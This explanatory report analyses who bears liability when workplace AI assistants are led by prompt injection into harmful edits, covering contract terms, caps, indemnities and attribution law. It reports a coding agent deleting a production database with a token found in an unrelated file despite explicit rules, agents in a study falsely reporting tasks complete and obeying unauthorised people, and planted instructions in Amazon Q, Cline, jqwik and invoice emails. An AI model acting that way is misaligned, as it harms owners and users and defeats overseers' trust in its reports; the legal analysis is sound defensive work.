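# Who Is Liable When a Workplace AI Assistant Is Manipulated into Harmful Edits

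## How an assistant is manipulated into a harmful edit, and who is involved

A workplace AI assistant is a program that reads a company's material and can change its documents, code or business records. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. Companies use assistants to update supplier files, close repair tickets and write software, usually in response to a short request from an employee.

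In a prompt injection attack, a stranger plants text in material the assistant reads, and the assistant sometimes treats that text as an instruction. The result may be a harmful edit, meaning a change, deletion or addition by the assistant that causes loss or injury. Neither the employee, the company nor the business that built the assistant wanted the edit. The attacker usually cannot be found, so liability, the legal duty to compensate for a loss, has to fall on somebody who meant no harm.

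### From a document to a changed record

An assistant's developer writes its standing instructions, the employee adds a request, and the software fetches the documents the request calls for. The model receives all of this as one run of text. A language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data and only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, as David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A sentence in a contractor's letter can therefore have the same effect as a sentence from the employee.

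The model produces only text, but ordinary software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as overwriting a field or deleting a file, using credentials that the company supplied. The accounting system carries out the request because it is valid and comes from an account with permission to make it. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that somebody with fewer privileges tricks into using its powers. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, and says the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. A doctored letter can therefore lead an assistant with write access to the supplier file to corrupt that file, whereas an assistant that can only summarise the letter would produce a bad summary.

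Prompt injection resembles an older attack called SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web page runs as a command to the database behind it. Programmers learned to send such text in a form that the database can't run as a command, and the attack is now rare. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equivalent fix. Training the model and marking outside text as data both make attacks harder, but some still succeed.

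If no developer can remove the risk of injection, a successful injection does not by itself prove that the developer was careless. But a company that knows the risk will remain has good reason to limit the damage. David C relays a simple rule that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's own. Under this rule, an assistant reading a message from an unknown correspondent should not be able to edit the company's supplier file, because the company would not let that correspondent edit it.

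### What each party controls

The attacker controls only the planted text. The model supplier trains the language model, which affects how readily it follows stray instructions. The developer makes and sells the assistant, writes its standing instructions, chooses its tools and decides whether it asks for confirmation before a risky change. One company may do both, but often a smaller company builds its assistant on another company's model.

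The deploying firm is the business that buys the assistant, connects it to the firm's systems and sets its permissions. The end user, normally one of the firm's employees, gives the assistant a task or approves its work. The outsider is a person or business that the edit harms and that has no contract for the assistant. Outsiders control none of this and may not know that the assistant exists.

In practice, the parties' roles are harder to separate. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, a consultant's commentary (Brinsa, 2026), gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant to draft a reply to a complaint. The employer has connected the assistant to customer records and outgoing email, and the developer has set it to send without confirmation. If the reply discloses private information, no single party's choice explains the result. Brinsa also warns that "developer" is a loose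 term, because a model maker, an application company and even the customer can each do part of the development.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents email accounts, file storage and the power to run commands, then had twenty researchers probe them for two weeks. In the eleven main case studies, some agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, and some took destructive actions. Several agents reported a task as complete when the state of the system contradicted the report. Other attempts to mislead the agents failed, and because the researchers were looking for failures, the study does not show how common such failures are. Each agent had an "owner" with administrative control. In a company, the firm holds that control, but the person who gives the task may be a clerk, who can be the last person to look at an edit without having had a say in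 what the assistant could access.

### Planted instructions in practice

In July 2025 an attacker put malicious instructions into version 1.84.0 of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, before its release. *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, traced the intrusion to an access token with too broad a scope, which let the attacker add code to the assistant's public source files. The instructions directed the assistant to delete local files and cloud resources, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025). A syntax error stopped them from running, and AWS found that they had changed no customer's systems. Had they run, customers who had restricted the assistant's permissions would have lost less, but only the developer could have kept the instructions out.

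The attack on Cline, another coding assistant, did reach users. The project used an AI bot to sort problem reports from the public. According to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the researcher Adnan Khan disclosed on 9 February 2026 that planted text could mislead the bot and, through it, affect the project's software releases. Eight days later, an unknown actor used the same flaw to publish an altered version of Cline. OSV's security advisory, *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), records a compromised publishing token and a changed configuration file. For about eight hours, everyone who installed or updated Cline also received a second AI agent they hadn't asked for. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) put the number of downloads at roughly 4,000. Those people had never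 dealt with the bot. The eight days between the public warning and the attack could support a claim of carelessness.

Johannes Link acted under his own name in the third incident. He maintains jqwik, a testing library for Java, and objects to AI coding agents using it. On 25 May 2026 he released a version whose output included an instruction to such agents to delete jqwik tests and code. In *The Jqwik Anti-AI Affair* (2026), Link points out that the release notes and the user guide both carried a warning. Snyk (2026) judged the real damage limited as of early June and reported that at least one major agent had noticed the instruction and not followed it. IT Question Answer's *Java Developer Weaponizes Hidden Bot Instructions to Protect Open-Source Project* mentions deleted test suites, but it is a weak source that rewrites another outlet's story. A company that lost its tests this way would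 know whom to sue, but it would also have to explain why it had used an agent with jqwik despite the warning against doing so in the library's manual.

All three incidents concern software, but the technique has spread to payments. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports an example from the security company Barracuda, in which an invoice email contained hidden instructions for an assistant to add a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details. The fraud still needed an employee to act on the task. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that Sublime Security, another security company, observed on 22 October 2026. Attackers sent financial controllers invoices for around 88,000 dollars, with hidden instructions for any assistant that read the email.

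Fraudsters have long diverted supplier payments by deceiving people. *Why invoice fraud remains a business risk as payments go digital* (Salvador, 2026) cites figures from the banking body UK Finance showing that invoice and mandate scams cost British victims £41.3 million in 2025, of which £28 million came from business and other non-personal accounts.

### PocketOS, where nobody attacked

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine job in a test environment. By his account, it hit a credential mismatch, found an access token in an unrelated file and used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's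 hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups on that volume, despite explicit safety rules in the project's configuration. The next morning, rental firms had no booking records for the customers at their counters.

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, writing that the token existed to manage web domains and that Railway's process for creating it gave no warning that it could also delete production data. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's reply for Railway, says that narrower tokens were available, whereas Crane says that Railway offered no way to restrict a token. The reply concedes that Railway's process did not make the right choice obvious. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full. Railway also extended its dashboard's 48-hour delay on deletions to its programming interface.

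Nobody planted text in this case, so there are fewer people to blame, and the dispute centres on why the product's agent broke its rules and why it could reach such a powerful token. After an injection, by contrast, the developer can argue that a criminal's intervening act was the true legal cause of the loss. This argument is respectable, but it weakens as the crime becomes easier to foresee, and after the incidents of 2025 and 2026 a developer would struggle to call prompt injection unforeseeable.

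The logs would also look different. Brinsa reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that when AI companies have claimed a system slipped out of human control, the audit trail later showed it doing what it had been told. An assistant manipulated through prompt injection also does what it is told, but the instructions come from a stranger.

The PocketOS agent broke its written rules, as Brinsa notes, but never exceeded the access it had. An assistant that follows planted text can also cause harm without exceeding its access. Whoever set the permissions therefore bears some responsibility, whether or not there was an attacker.

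### The property-firm case

Suppose a property manager, a firm that looks after rented homes, uses an assistant to keep its contractor records and repair jobs up to date. A fraudster sends a false contractor document with planted text inside. The assistant reads it during ordinary work and prepares a batch of 140 edits. One edit changes the contractor's bank details. Others mark open jobs as done, including a boiler inspection. A clerk approves the batch.

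The firm then pays 400,000 euros to the fraudster, believing it is paying the contractor, and spends another 50,000 euros restoring its records. Nobody inspects the boiler, and its fumes poison a tenant, whose damages (compensation for the injury) come to 200,000 euros. The firm has paid the developer 60,000 euros in fees over the last twelve months.

Arzu Abbasova describes a similar case in *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published in December 2026 by RUSI, a London security institute. A very small business lets an agent pay routine invoices below £1,000, and hidden text in an invoice causes the agent to divert a payment. Abbasova asks whether the bank must refund it and finds the British rules unclear, because they assume that the fraudster deceived a person. Nobody approved that payment, but someone did approve the edits in the property-firm case, so everyone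 else involved can blame that person.

The losses also differ in kind. The 400,000 euros are pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. Courts are often reluctant to award damages for it when the parties have no contract with each other. The cost of restoring the records is harder to classify, since legal systems disagree on whether data count as property. The tenant's poisoning is personal injury, which the law protects against most strongly.

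An injured party has four main routes to compensation. The first is contract law, under which a party that breaks its promise owes the other for the resulting loss. The contract may include a liability cap, which limits what one party can recover from the other, often to the last twelve months' fees, and an indemnity, which is a promise to pay for claims that others bring against the other party. The tenant normally cannot use the agreement for the assistant because they never signed it. The second route is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care and does not require a contract. The third is strict product liability, under which the maker of a defective product pays without proof of carelessness, mainly for injury and damage to private property. The fourth is breach of regulation. A breach often leads to a fine, which does not compensate the victim,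 but some laws also give victims a claim, and the breach can help to prove negligence.

How far the third route applies to AI is in dispute. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo says American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence, and the standard of reasonable care for AI is not fully settled. Anat Lior, another law professor, thinks the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that the companies that host and deploy the models should bear some when their choices contribute to the harm.

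The fraudster is liable for the stolen money and the repair of the records, and very probably for the tenant's injury as well. But victims rarely find the fraudster, and one who is found can rarely pay, so the claims that matter are those between the remaining parties. Under joint and several liability, an injured person can collect the whole loss from any one of the liable parties, so the tenant could recover all 200,000 euros from whichever of them has the money. The developer and the firm can both argue that the clerk should have caught the false edits. That argument assumes the clerk had a review duty, which is an obligation to check the assistant's work before it takes effect or anyone relies on it.

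## What vendor contracts make the customer bear

The property firm's claim for its own loss of 450,000 euros starts with its contract with the developer. A firm of that size seldom negotiates such a contract. It accepts the developer's standard terms by clicking a button or approving an order form, and such terms leave most of the loss from a harmful edit with the customer.

Anthropic and OpenAI both supply models to other developers and sell their own assistants. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* govern business use and took effect on 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas, a website that archives such documents. ConductAtlas also reports that OpenAI has replaced its May 2025 business agreement with a version dated 1 January 2026. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, add rules for particular features and override the main agreement where the two conflict.

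### Warranties

A warranty is a contractual promise about what the seller supplies, and a buyer who shows that the seller broke it can claim damages. Anthropic supplies its services and their outputs "as is" and disclaims any promise that they are accurate, complete or free of errors. It warrants only that it has authority to enter the contract and that doing so does not break its own corporate rules. Anthropic therefore breaches no warranty if its model follows planted instructions too readily.

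OpenAI promises slightly more in its May 2025 agreement, which says the services will "conform in all material respects with the Documentation", including documentation it makes public. If a help page states that the assistant always asks before changing payment details, and the assistant changes them without asking, the customer has a claim. A help page that warns of prompt injection works against the customer, because an assistant that follows an injected instruction is then behaving as documented. A careful buyer would save a copy of those pages on the day of purchase.

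OpenAI also agrees to follow a separate document called the Security Measures. Of all its promises, this one is the most likely to cover a security failure, but it may not fit prompt injection well. The agreement refers to "administrative, technical, or physical security features", which suggests access controls and encryption more than a model's ability to distinguish instructions from data. In the property-firm case, nobody broke into the developer's systems. A customer in that position would have to show that the developer broke a specific commitment in the Security Measures and that keeping it would have prevented the edit.

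### Responsibility for the assistant's actions

Under its contract with Anthropic, a business customer is responsible for all activity under its account and for judging "where human review is appropriate" before it uses an output. It must also tell its users not to rely on factual statements in outputs without checking them independently. This includes an entry recording that somebody has inspected a boiler. The terms do not require review of every edit, so the customer must decide which edits need it and bear the consequences if it decides badly.

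Under OpenAI's November 2026 terms, the customer decides what access and authority to give agents and is "responsible for actions they take" on its behalf. The customer must provide oversight suited to the task and its possible consequences, including "reviewing actions and communications". If an agent makes payments, the customer must monitor its accounts and promptly report errors to the bank.

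These duties fall on the firm because it is the contracting party. The clerk who approved the 140 edits did not agree to the contract, and whether anyone can fairly pass the duties on to the clerk is a separate question.

The phrase "on your behalf" is open to dispute. The firm could argue that an assistant obeying a fraudster acts for the fraudster, and OpenAI would reply that the customer chose how much access to give it. Other vendors' clauses leave less room for dispute. PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'* collects such clauses, though PromptArmor sells a service that monitors them and has an interest in making them sound alarming. It reports that Docker, which makes tools for software developers, disclaims liability for an agent's actions "regardless of whether such actions were authorized, anticipated, or foreseeable", which clearly covers actions caused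 by an injected instruction.

Splunk, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, requires customers to review and approve what its AI features propose. PromptArmor reads Splunk's terms as leaving it liable for defects in those features and for gross negligence (extreme carelessness). That gives a customer a stronger basis for a claim than Anthropic's terms do, since weak resistance to prompt injection is arguably a defect. Splunk could answer that every language model has this weakness. A customer that skipped the required review might even have to indemnify Splunk.

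Vendor contracts also leave customers with the risks of connected services. OpenAI's customers use third-party apps at their own risk and must not enable one unless they "know and trust" it. That condition helps firms avoid dishonest apps, but it doesn't protect them from hostile content that arrives through trustworthy ones, such as an email attachment. PromptArmor reports that LexisNexis, a legal research company, disclaims liability for reliance on web content that its AI retrieves, although web pages are an obvious place to plant malicious instructions. ElevenLabs, whose products generate speech and video, accepts no liability for anything connected with an outside provider, including the providers of the models it uses. Under that clause, a customer harmed by such a model would have no claim against ElevenLabs, and the customer usually has no contract with the model supplier.

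### Excluded losses and the liability cap

A customer who proves a breach still has to show that the contract allows recovery of the loss. Anthropic excludes indirect and consequential losses, which are roughly those that do not follow naturally from the breach, though lawyers disagree about where the line falls. Its examples include lost profits, revenue, goodwill and data. Anthropic also caps liability for any remaining losses at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. The exclusion and the cap extend to claims in negligence and strict product liability. They apply to both parties, so they also protect the customer if Anthropic sues.

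OpenAI excludes a similar range of losses but does not mention lost data by name. The exclusion does not apply in some situations, including gross negligence and a breach of OpenAI's Security Measures. The liability cap has no exception for a breach of the Security Measures. Its exceptions are gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities and unpaid fees, and the excerpt of the current agreement on ConductAtlas has the same ones. A customer who proved that OpenAI had broken its security promises could therefore claim for more kinds of loss, but normally still for no more than a year's fees.

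*Agentic AI* (February 2026), an analysis by the law firm Clifford Chance, observes that technology contracts tend to exclude the losses a faulty agent is most likely to cause. Its examples include lost profits from a mispriced product and a database deleted by a coding agent, as happened to PocketOS.

If the property firm had bought its assistant on terms like Anthropic's, it would first have to show that the developer broke a promise, which would be hard because a developer that supplies a product "as is" promises little. The developer would then argue that the 50,000 euros spent on restoring records was a loss of data, which the terms exclude. The list of excluded losses does not name the 400,000 euros paid to the fraudster, so the parties would argue about whether that loss was direct. The firm has the better case here, because a wrong account number in a supplier file leads quite naturally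 to a payment into the wrong account. The developer would answer that the money was lost because the firm paid without telephoning the contractor.

If the firm won every one of these arguments, it would collect 60,000 euros, the most the cap allows, and remain 390,000 euros short. If it also had to bear the tenant's damages of 200,000 euros, the shortfall would be 590,000 euros. A firm that can't prove a breach receives nothing. Anthropic's customers in Europe must also bring their claims before an arbitrator in Dublin, and the cost could absorb much of a 60,000 euro award.

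A cap of this type depends on the price of the assistant, but the possible loss depends on what the assistant can access. A cheap subscription with write access to the supplier file exposes a firm to losses many times the fees it pays, and connecting the assistant to another system increases that exposure without necessarily raising the cap.

### Indemnities in both directions

Developers promise to cover some claims by outsiders. Anthropic will defend a business customer against claims that the customer's paid use of the service, or the resulting output, infringes intellectual property rights such as copyright, and will pay the judgment. OpenAI makes a similar promise. Neither indemnity covers claims by a poisoned tenant, an unpaid contractor or any other victim of a harmful edit.

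The indemnities customers give can reach further. Anthropic's customers must cover third-party claims related to their inputs or other data they provide. OpenAI's customers must cover claims related to "Customer Content", which includes both input and output. The liability cap does not apply to any of these indemnities.

Anthropic defines inputs as submissions by the customer or its users. The property firm never meant to submit a fraudster's instructions, but its software passed the document to the model, so a developer with the same clause would call the planted text an input. On that reading, if an outsider sued the developer, the developer could claim the full amount from the firm. Under Anthropic's terms, the customer need not indemnify Anthropic to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the agreement. These exceptions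 do not include ordinary negligence, although courts in many places require clear wording before they make one party pay for another's negligence.

A small developer that builds its assistant on a model from Anthropic or OpenAI is the customer under these terms. It can recover at most a year of its own fees from the model supplier, and OpenAI also requires it to provide an indemnity for claims related to the application it has built. The developer can hardly afford to offer its own customers generous terms, so it has good reason to copy the supplier's caps and disclaimers into its own contract. The property firm cannot pass them on to anyone else.

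### Beta features and personal subscriptions

Customers get less contractual protection for beta features. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, beta services come "as-is" and without indemnity, and Anthropic's liability is capped at $1,000 or the last twelve months' fees, whichever is lower. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI currently accepts "no liability" for beta services. In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI stated that these services had not gone through the same security measures and auditing as its finished products.

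If the property firm's assistant had edited records through a preview feature on such terms, the most the firm could recover would fall from 60,000 euros to about 1,000 dollars, or to nothing. An administrator can cause this by switching on a setting, and may not realise that doing so changes the firm's legal position.

The terms that apply also depend on the subscription. Anthropic applies its business terms to Team and Enterprise plans and to programs that connect directly to its models. Its Free, Pro and Max plans for individuals fall under consumer terms, even when the person uses the same tools, such as the coding assistant Claude Code. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the user is responsible for all actions the service takes and should not rely on any of them without independent confirmation. Anthropic's liability is capped at the greater of six months' fees and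 100 dollars. The user also indemnifies Anthropic against claims arising from their access to the service.

A clerk who used a personal subscription for the firm's work would therefore be a party to the contract and could owe that indemnity personally. The clerk would owe the developer nothing by contract if the work were done under the firm's business plan. Consumer law may invalidate some of these terms, but a court might not treat someone updating an employer's supplier file as a consumer.

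### JPMorgan Chase's terms for customers' agents

Firms that use an AI assistant also have contracts with their banks, which are not parties to the contract for the assistant. JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026), updated on 18 March, covers online banking for personal and business accounts. If a customer lets an AI agent log in with the customer's credentials, the bank will treat the agent's instructions as the customer's own, and it accepts no obligation to investigate whether they are valid. The customer must monitor the agent and is responsible if it "performs unintended actions or exceeds the authority you gave it".

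A payment that an agent makes because of planted text is clearly an unintended action, so the clause leaves the loss with the customer. The clause would not affect the property-firm case, because the firm made the payment itself, using records that the assistant had corrupted. If the assistant had logged in and paid, a firm whose account had these terms would struggle to claim that it never authorised the transfer. But JPMorgan Chase accepts that its limits on liability do not cancel any legal duty to act in good faith and with reasonable care, so a customer could still argue that the bank ignored obvious signs of fraud.

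JPMorgan Chase's website *Terms of use* contain the same sentence about exceeding authority, and also require agents to answer truthfully when anyone asks whether they are human. PromptArmor objects that no language model can do this every time. If PromptArmor is right, a customer can break the bank's terms because of agent behaviour that the customer has no sure way to prevent.

### How common such terms are

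Commentators often cite two figures as evidence that AI contracts are one-sided. The first is that 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability, and the second is that only 17% warrant regulatory compliance. PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* attributes the second figure to an analysis by CodeX, a centre at Stanford Law School, of data from TermScout, a company that rates technology contracts. According to the article, 17% of AI contracts clearly commit to following all applicable laws, compared with 36% of ordinary online software contracts, and 33% of AI vendors offer protection against third-party intellectual property claims, compared with a market average of 58%. The article doesn't give the number of contracts or the period in which TermScout collected them, and it doesn't include the 88% figure.

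Even with a proper sample, the figures would not settle much. Anthropic agrees to comply with the laws that apply to it in providing the service, so its terms would presumably count among the 17%. That commitment helps the victim of a harmful edit only if some law required better protection against prompt injection. Fee-based caps like those in the 88% were normal in software contracts before anyone sold AI assistants.

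### What larger buyers negotiate

Clifford Chance advises customers with high-value or bespoke projects to ask for AI-specific warranties, wider indemnities, higher liability caps and rights to audit the agent. Buyers of off-the-shelf tools may get none of these. The firm expects suppliers to make more concessions as adoption grows, as they did when online software was new.

As a compromise, the parties could keep the ordinary cap and add a higher one for security failures. If the property firm had obtained a security cap of five times its annual fees, it could have recovered at most 300,000 euros, leaving a shortfall of 150,000. Recovery would also depend on how the contract defined a security failure. A clause that covers only unauthorised access to the developer's systems would not help, because the assistant had authority to open the supplier file and change it. The buyer needs a definition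 that covers instructions planted in material the assistant reads.

Clifford Chance warns that older contracts often give customers no right to see an agent's logs, suspend it or get the supplier's help with an investigation. Without a record of what the assistant read before it changed the bank details, the property firm might not be able to show that planted text caused the edit. The developer could then suggest that the clerk had given a poor instruction.

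A buyer can also ask for an outcome-based service, in which the vendor sells a finished result, such as accurate contractor records, instead of access to software. The buyer pays only if the result meets an agreed standard. If the records contain a false bank account number, the vendor has failed to deliver what it sold, which largely prevents it from arguing that it supplied the software "as is". But the arrangement doesn't by itself raise the liability cap, so the vendor could refund its fee for that month without repaying the 400,000 euros.

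Even a very large buyer may not be able to negotiate a higher liability cap. In April 2026 the US government's purchasing agency approved a version of the agreement with OpenAI that removes the customer's duty to indemnify. It also exempts fraud, and death or injury caused by the supplier's negligence, from the cap. Bargaining power does not fully explain these changes, because federal law restricts open-ended indemnities by government agencies. The approved version kept the "as is" clause and the cap of twelve months' fees, so an agency that lost money through a diverted payment would normally face the same cap as any other customer.

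For a small firm, Clifford Chance's more practical advice is to limit the agent's authority and keep it from taking irreversible actions. If the property firm had barred its assistant from changing bank details, the fraudster's document could not have led to this payment, and the terms of the cap would have mattered much less.

### Where the law overrides the contract

Developers write their exclusions to apply as far as the law permits, and that limit depends on which law governs the contract. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose Irish law for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and California law for everyone else.

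California's Civil Code bars a party from contracting out of responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a case about a child who drowned at a summer camp, the state's Supreme Court held that a release from liability for future gross negligence is also generally unenforceable. It described gross negligence as a lack of even scant care, or an extreme departure from ordinary conduct. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury either, though businesses may still limit them for an ordinary breach of contract.

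The point matters more to Anthropic's customers, because OpenAI already exempts gross negligence from its liability cap. One successful injection would not come close to proving gross negligence. A customer would have a stronger case against a developer that knew of a working attack on its product, could have blocked it cheaply and did nothing for months.

Judges in the United Kingdom have wider powers. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business can never exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. When it deals on its own standard terms, its other exclusions must be reasonable, and it has to prove that they are. The court looks at bargaining power, the resources of the party relying on the cap, and whether that party could have insured against the liability.

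The Court of Appeal reached opposite results on liability caps in two software cases. In *St Albans City and District Council v. International Computers* (1996), faulty software overstated a council's population, and the council set its local tax too low. The court refused to enforce a cap of £100,000 against a loss of more than a million, citing the supplier's size and its £50 million of insurance. In *Watford Electronics v. Sanderson* (2001), it upheld a cap equal to the price of the system, roughly £105,000, against a claim for £5.5 million, because two experienced businesses of similar bargaining strength had negotiated over the price and the terms. A property manager that clicked "I agree" looks more like the council, although the assistant's developer may be a small company with little insurance.

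German law is the most favourable to the firm. Courts there review standard terms even between businesses, and a developer cannot use such terms to escape liability for gross negligence. For duties central to the contract, it cannot cap its liability below the typical, foreseeable loss. Fraudsters divert supplier payments so often that a loss of 400,000 euros is arguably foreseeable when an assistant manages bank details, so a cap of 60,000 euros would probably be invalid. German courts strike out an invalid clause entirely instead of reducing it to what the law would allow, and the ordinary statutory rules then apply, with no cap. This protection covers only standard terms, so a large buyer that genuinely negotiates its cap may lose the right to challenge it.

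The choice of Irish law keeps many customers from using these rules. A German firm that contracts with Anthropic's Irish company generally cannot rely on the German review of standard terms. A British firm can invoke the 1977 Act only if the developer chose foreign law wholly or mainly to evade it. Irish legislation leaves businesses largely free to exclude the terms it would otherwise imply into a contract for services. The property firm would therefore do better to contract with a local developer under local law than with a multinational on its standard terms.

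None of these contracts binds the tenant, and EU product liability law bars a manufacturer from using a contract to limit its liability to an injured person.

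## When the deploying firm answers for its assistant's acts

The tenant and the unpaid contractor have no contract for the assistant, so they will claim first against the property firm. The firm may reply that a program changed the records on a fraudster's instructions and that nobody at the firm wanted the changes. That reply raises the question of whose act the changes were in law, which is called attribution. Carelessness by the firm in setting up or supervising the assistant is a separate ground of liability.

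The assistant cannot be the defendant. Frankfurt Kurnit, a New York law firm, points out in a 2026 analysis that an AI agent cannot pay damages or appear in court, and expects American courts not to treat it as a legal person. Lawyers can treat the assistant as a tool, as an "electronic agent" that makes contracts for its user, or as something like an employee. In all three cases the victim's claim is against the deploying firm, but what the victim has to prove differs.

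### A tool, an electronic agent or something like an employee

If a firm's accounting software prints a wrong invoice, the invoice is still the firm's, and nobody asks whether the software had authority to print it. Likewise, a false entry in the repair register is the firm's own. But the firm does not automatically owe damages for it. People who use tools generally pay for harm only if they were careless, so the tenant would still have to prove fault unless a stricter rule applies.

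Contract law has a more specific rule. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute adopted by every American state except New York, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts or responds independently, without a person's review. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew the terms. Despite the word "agent", the act's commentary treats the program as a tool and holds its user responsible for the results. The commentary leaves courts to adapt the definition if AI one day becomes able to act autonomously.

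If the planted text had caused the assistant to order forty boilers from an honest wholesaler, Section 10 of the Act, which deals with errors, would give the firm little help. When the parties have agreed on a procedure for catching errors and only one follows it, that party can escape an error the other would have caught by following it too. The firm might avoid the order, for example, if the wholesaler had promised to telephone before filling large orders and did not. Section 10 also lets an individual undo a mistake made while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, if the program gave no chance to correct it. The individual must report the mistake promptly, take reasonable steps to return any goods and have received no benefit from them. This rule protects a shopper who types 100 instead of 10, but not a business whose own program made the mistake.

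Other errors fall under the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake, which usually holds a party to its own mistake unless the other side knew or should have known of it. A program can't know anything in the legal sense, so courts have to ask what a person knew. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led to automated trades at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed them. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the exchange had no right to reverse the trades. The majority asked what the programmer of the winning party's software had known when he wrote it, and found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake. That test suits software with fixed rules better than a language model, whose responses no programmer wrote in advance.

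The United Nations' Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), a template for national legislation, comes closer to the problem of prompt injection. Unless the parties agree otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. However, the other party cannot rely on an action if that party knew or should have known that the user could not reasonably have expected it. For example, a wholesaler that had never sold the firm more than two boilers might have to ask about an order for forty.

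These rules do not directly cover the property-firm case, because changing an account number in an internal file does not form a contract. The clerk also reviewed the batch, so the assistant was arguably not acting as an electronic agent. The clerk approved the edits as part of the job, so the approval is the firm's act under ordinary law.

Treating the assistant like an employee would help victims most. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them well. But the rule requires a wrong by the employee, and software has no legal duties and can't be legally careless. A court would have to ask whether a human who made the same edits would have been at fault. The outcome would also vary by country. Under section 831 of Germany's Civil Code, an employer can escape this kind of liability, even for human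 staff, by proving that it selected and supervised them with care.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known ruling on attribution, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns a chatbot that nobody had attacked. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied within the 90 days and got no refund, although an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

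Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The phrase "a separate legal entity" is the tribunal's, though commentators often attribute it to the airline. The tribunal held that the chatbot was simply part of the website, and that the company was responsible for everything on the site.

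Besides attributing the chatbot's statements to Air Canada, the tribunal had to find negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have found the correct page, because the airline could not explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

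The decision carries little weight as precedent. Alexander Holburn's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* describes the tribunal as an online body for claims of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars. It decided this case on written submissions. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked and did not produce the contract terms it relied on. A better-prepared defendant might have shown what care it had taken, and one whose chatbot had been under attack would have had more arguments to make. The tribunal's point about attribution is still hard to fault, since a business is the publisher of the statements it puts out through a program.

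### When the vendor is the customer's agent

A California lawsuit concerns when the company that supplies the software can also be liable. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells personnel software, after companies using its screening tools rejected him for more than 100 positions. He alleges that the tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday was never his prospective employer, but in July 2024 a federal court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent, in the legal sense of a party that acts for another.

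Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court found it plausible that customers had delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting and advancing candidates. The court did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited anyone. The alleged agent is Workday, not its software, although Frankfurt Kurnit's summary blurs the two. The agent theory works because, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*, an employer's agent can count as an "employer" under the federal discrimination statutes.

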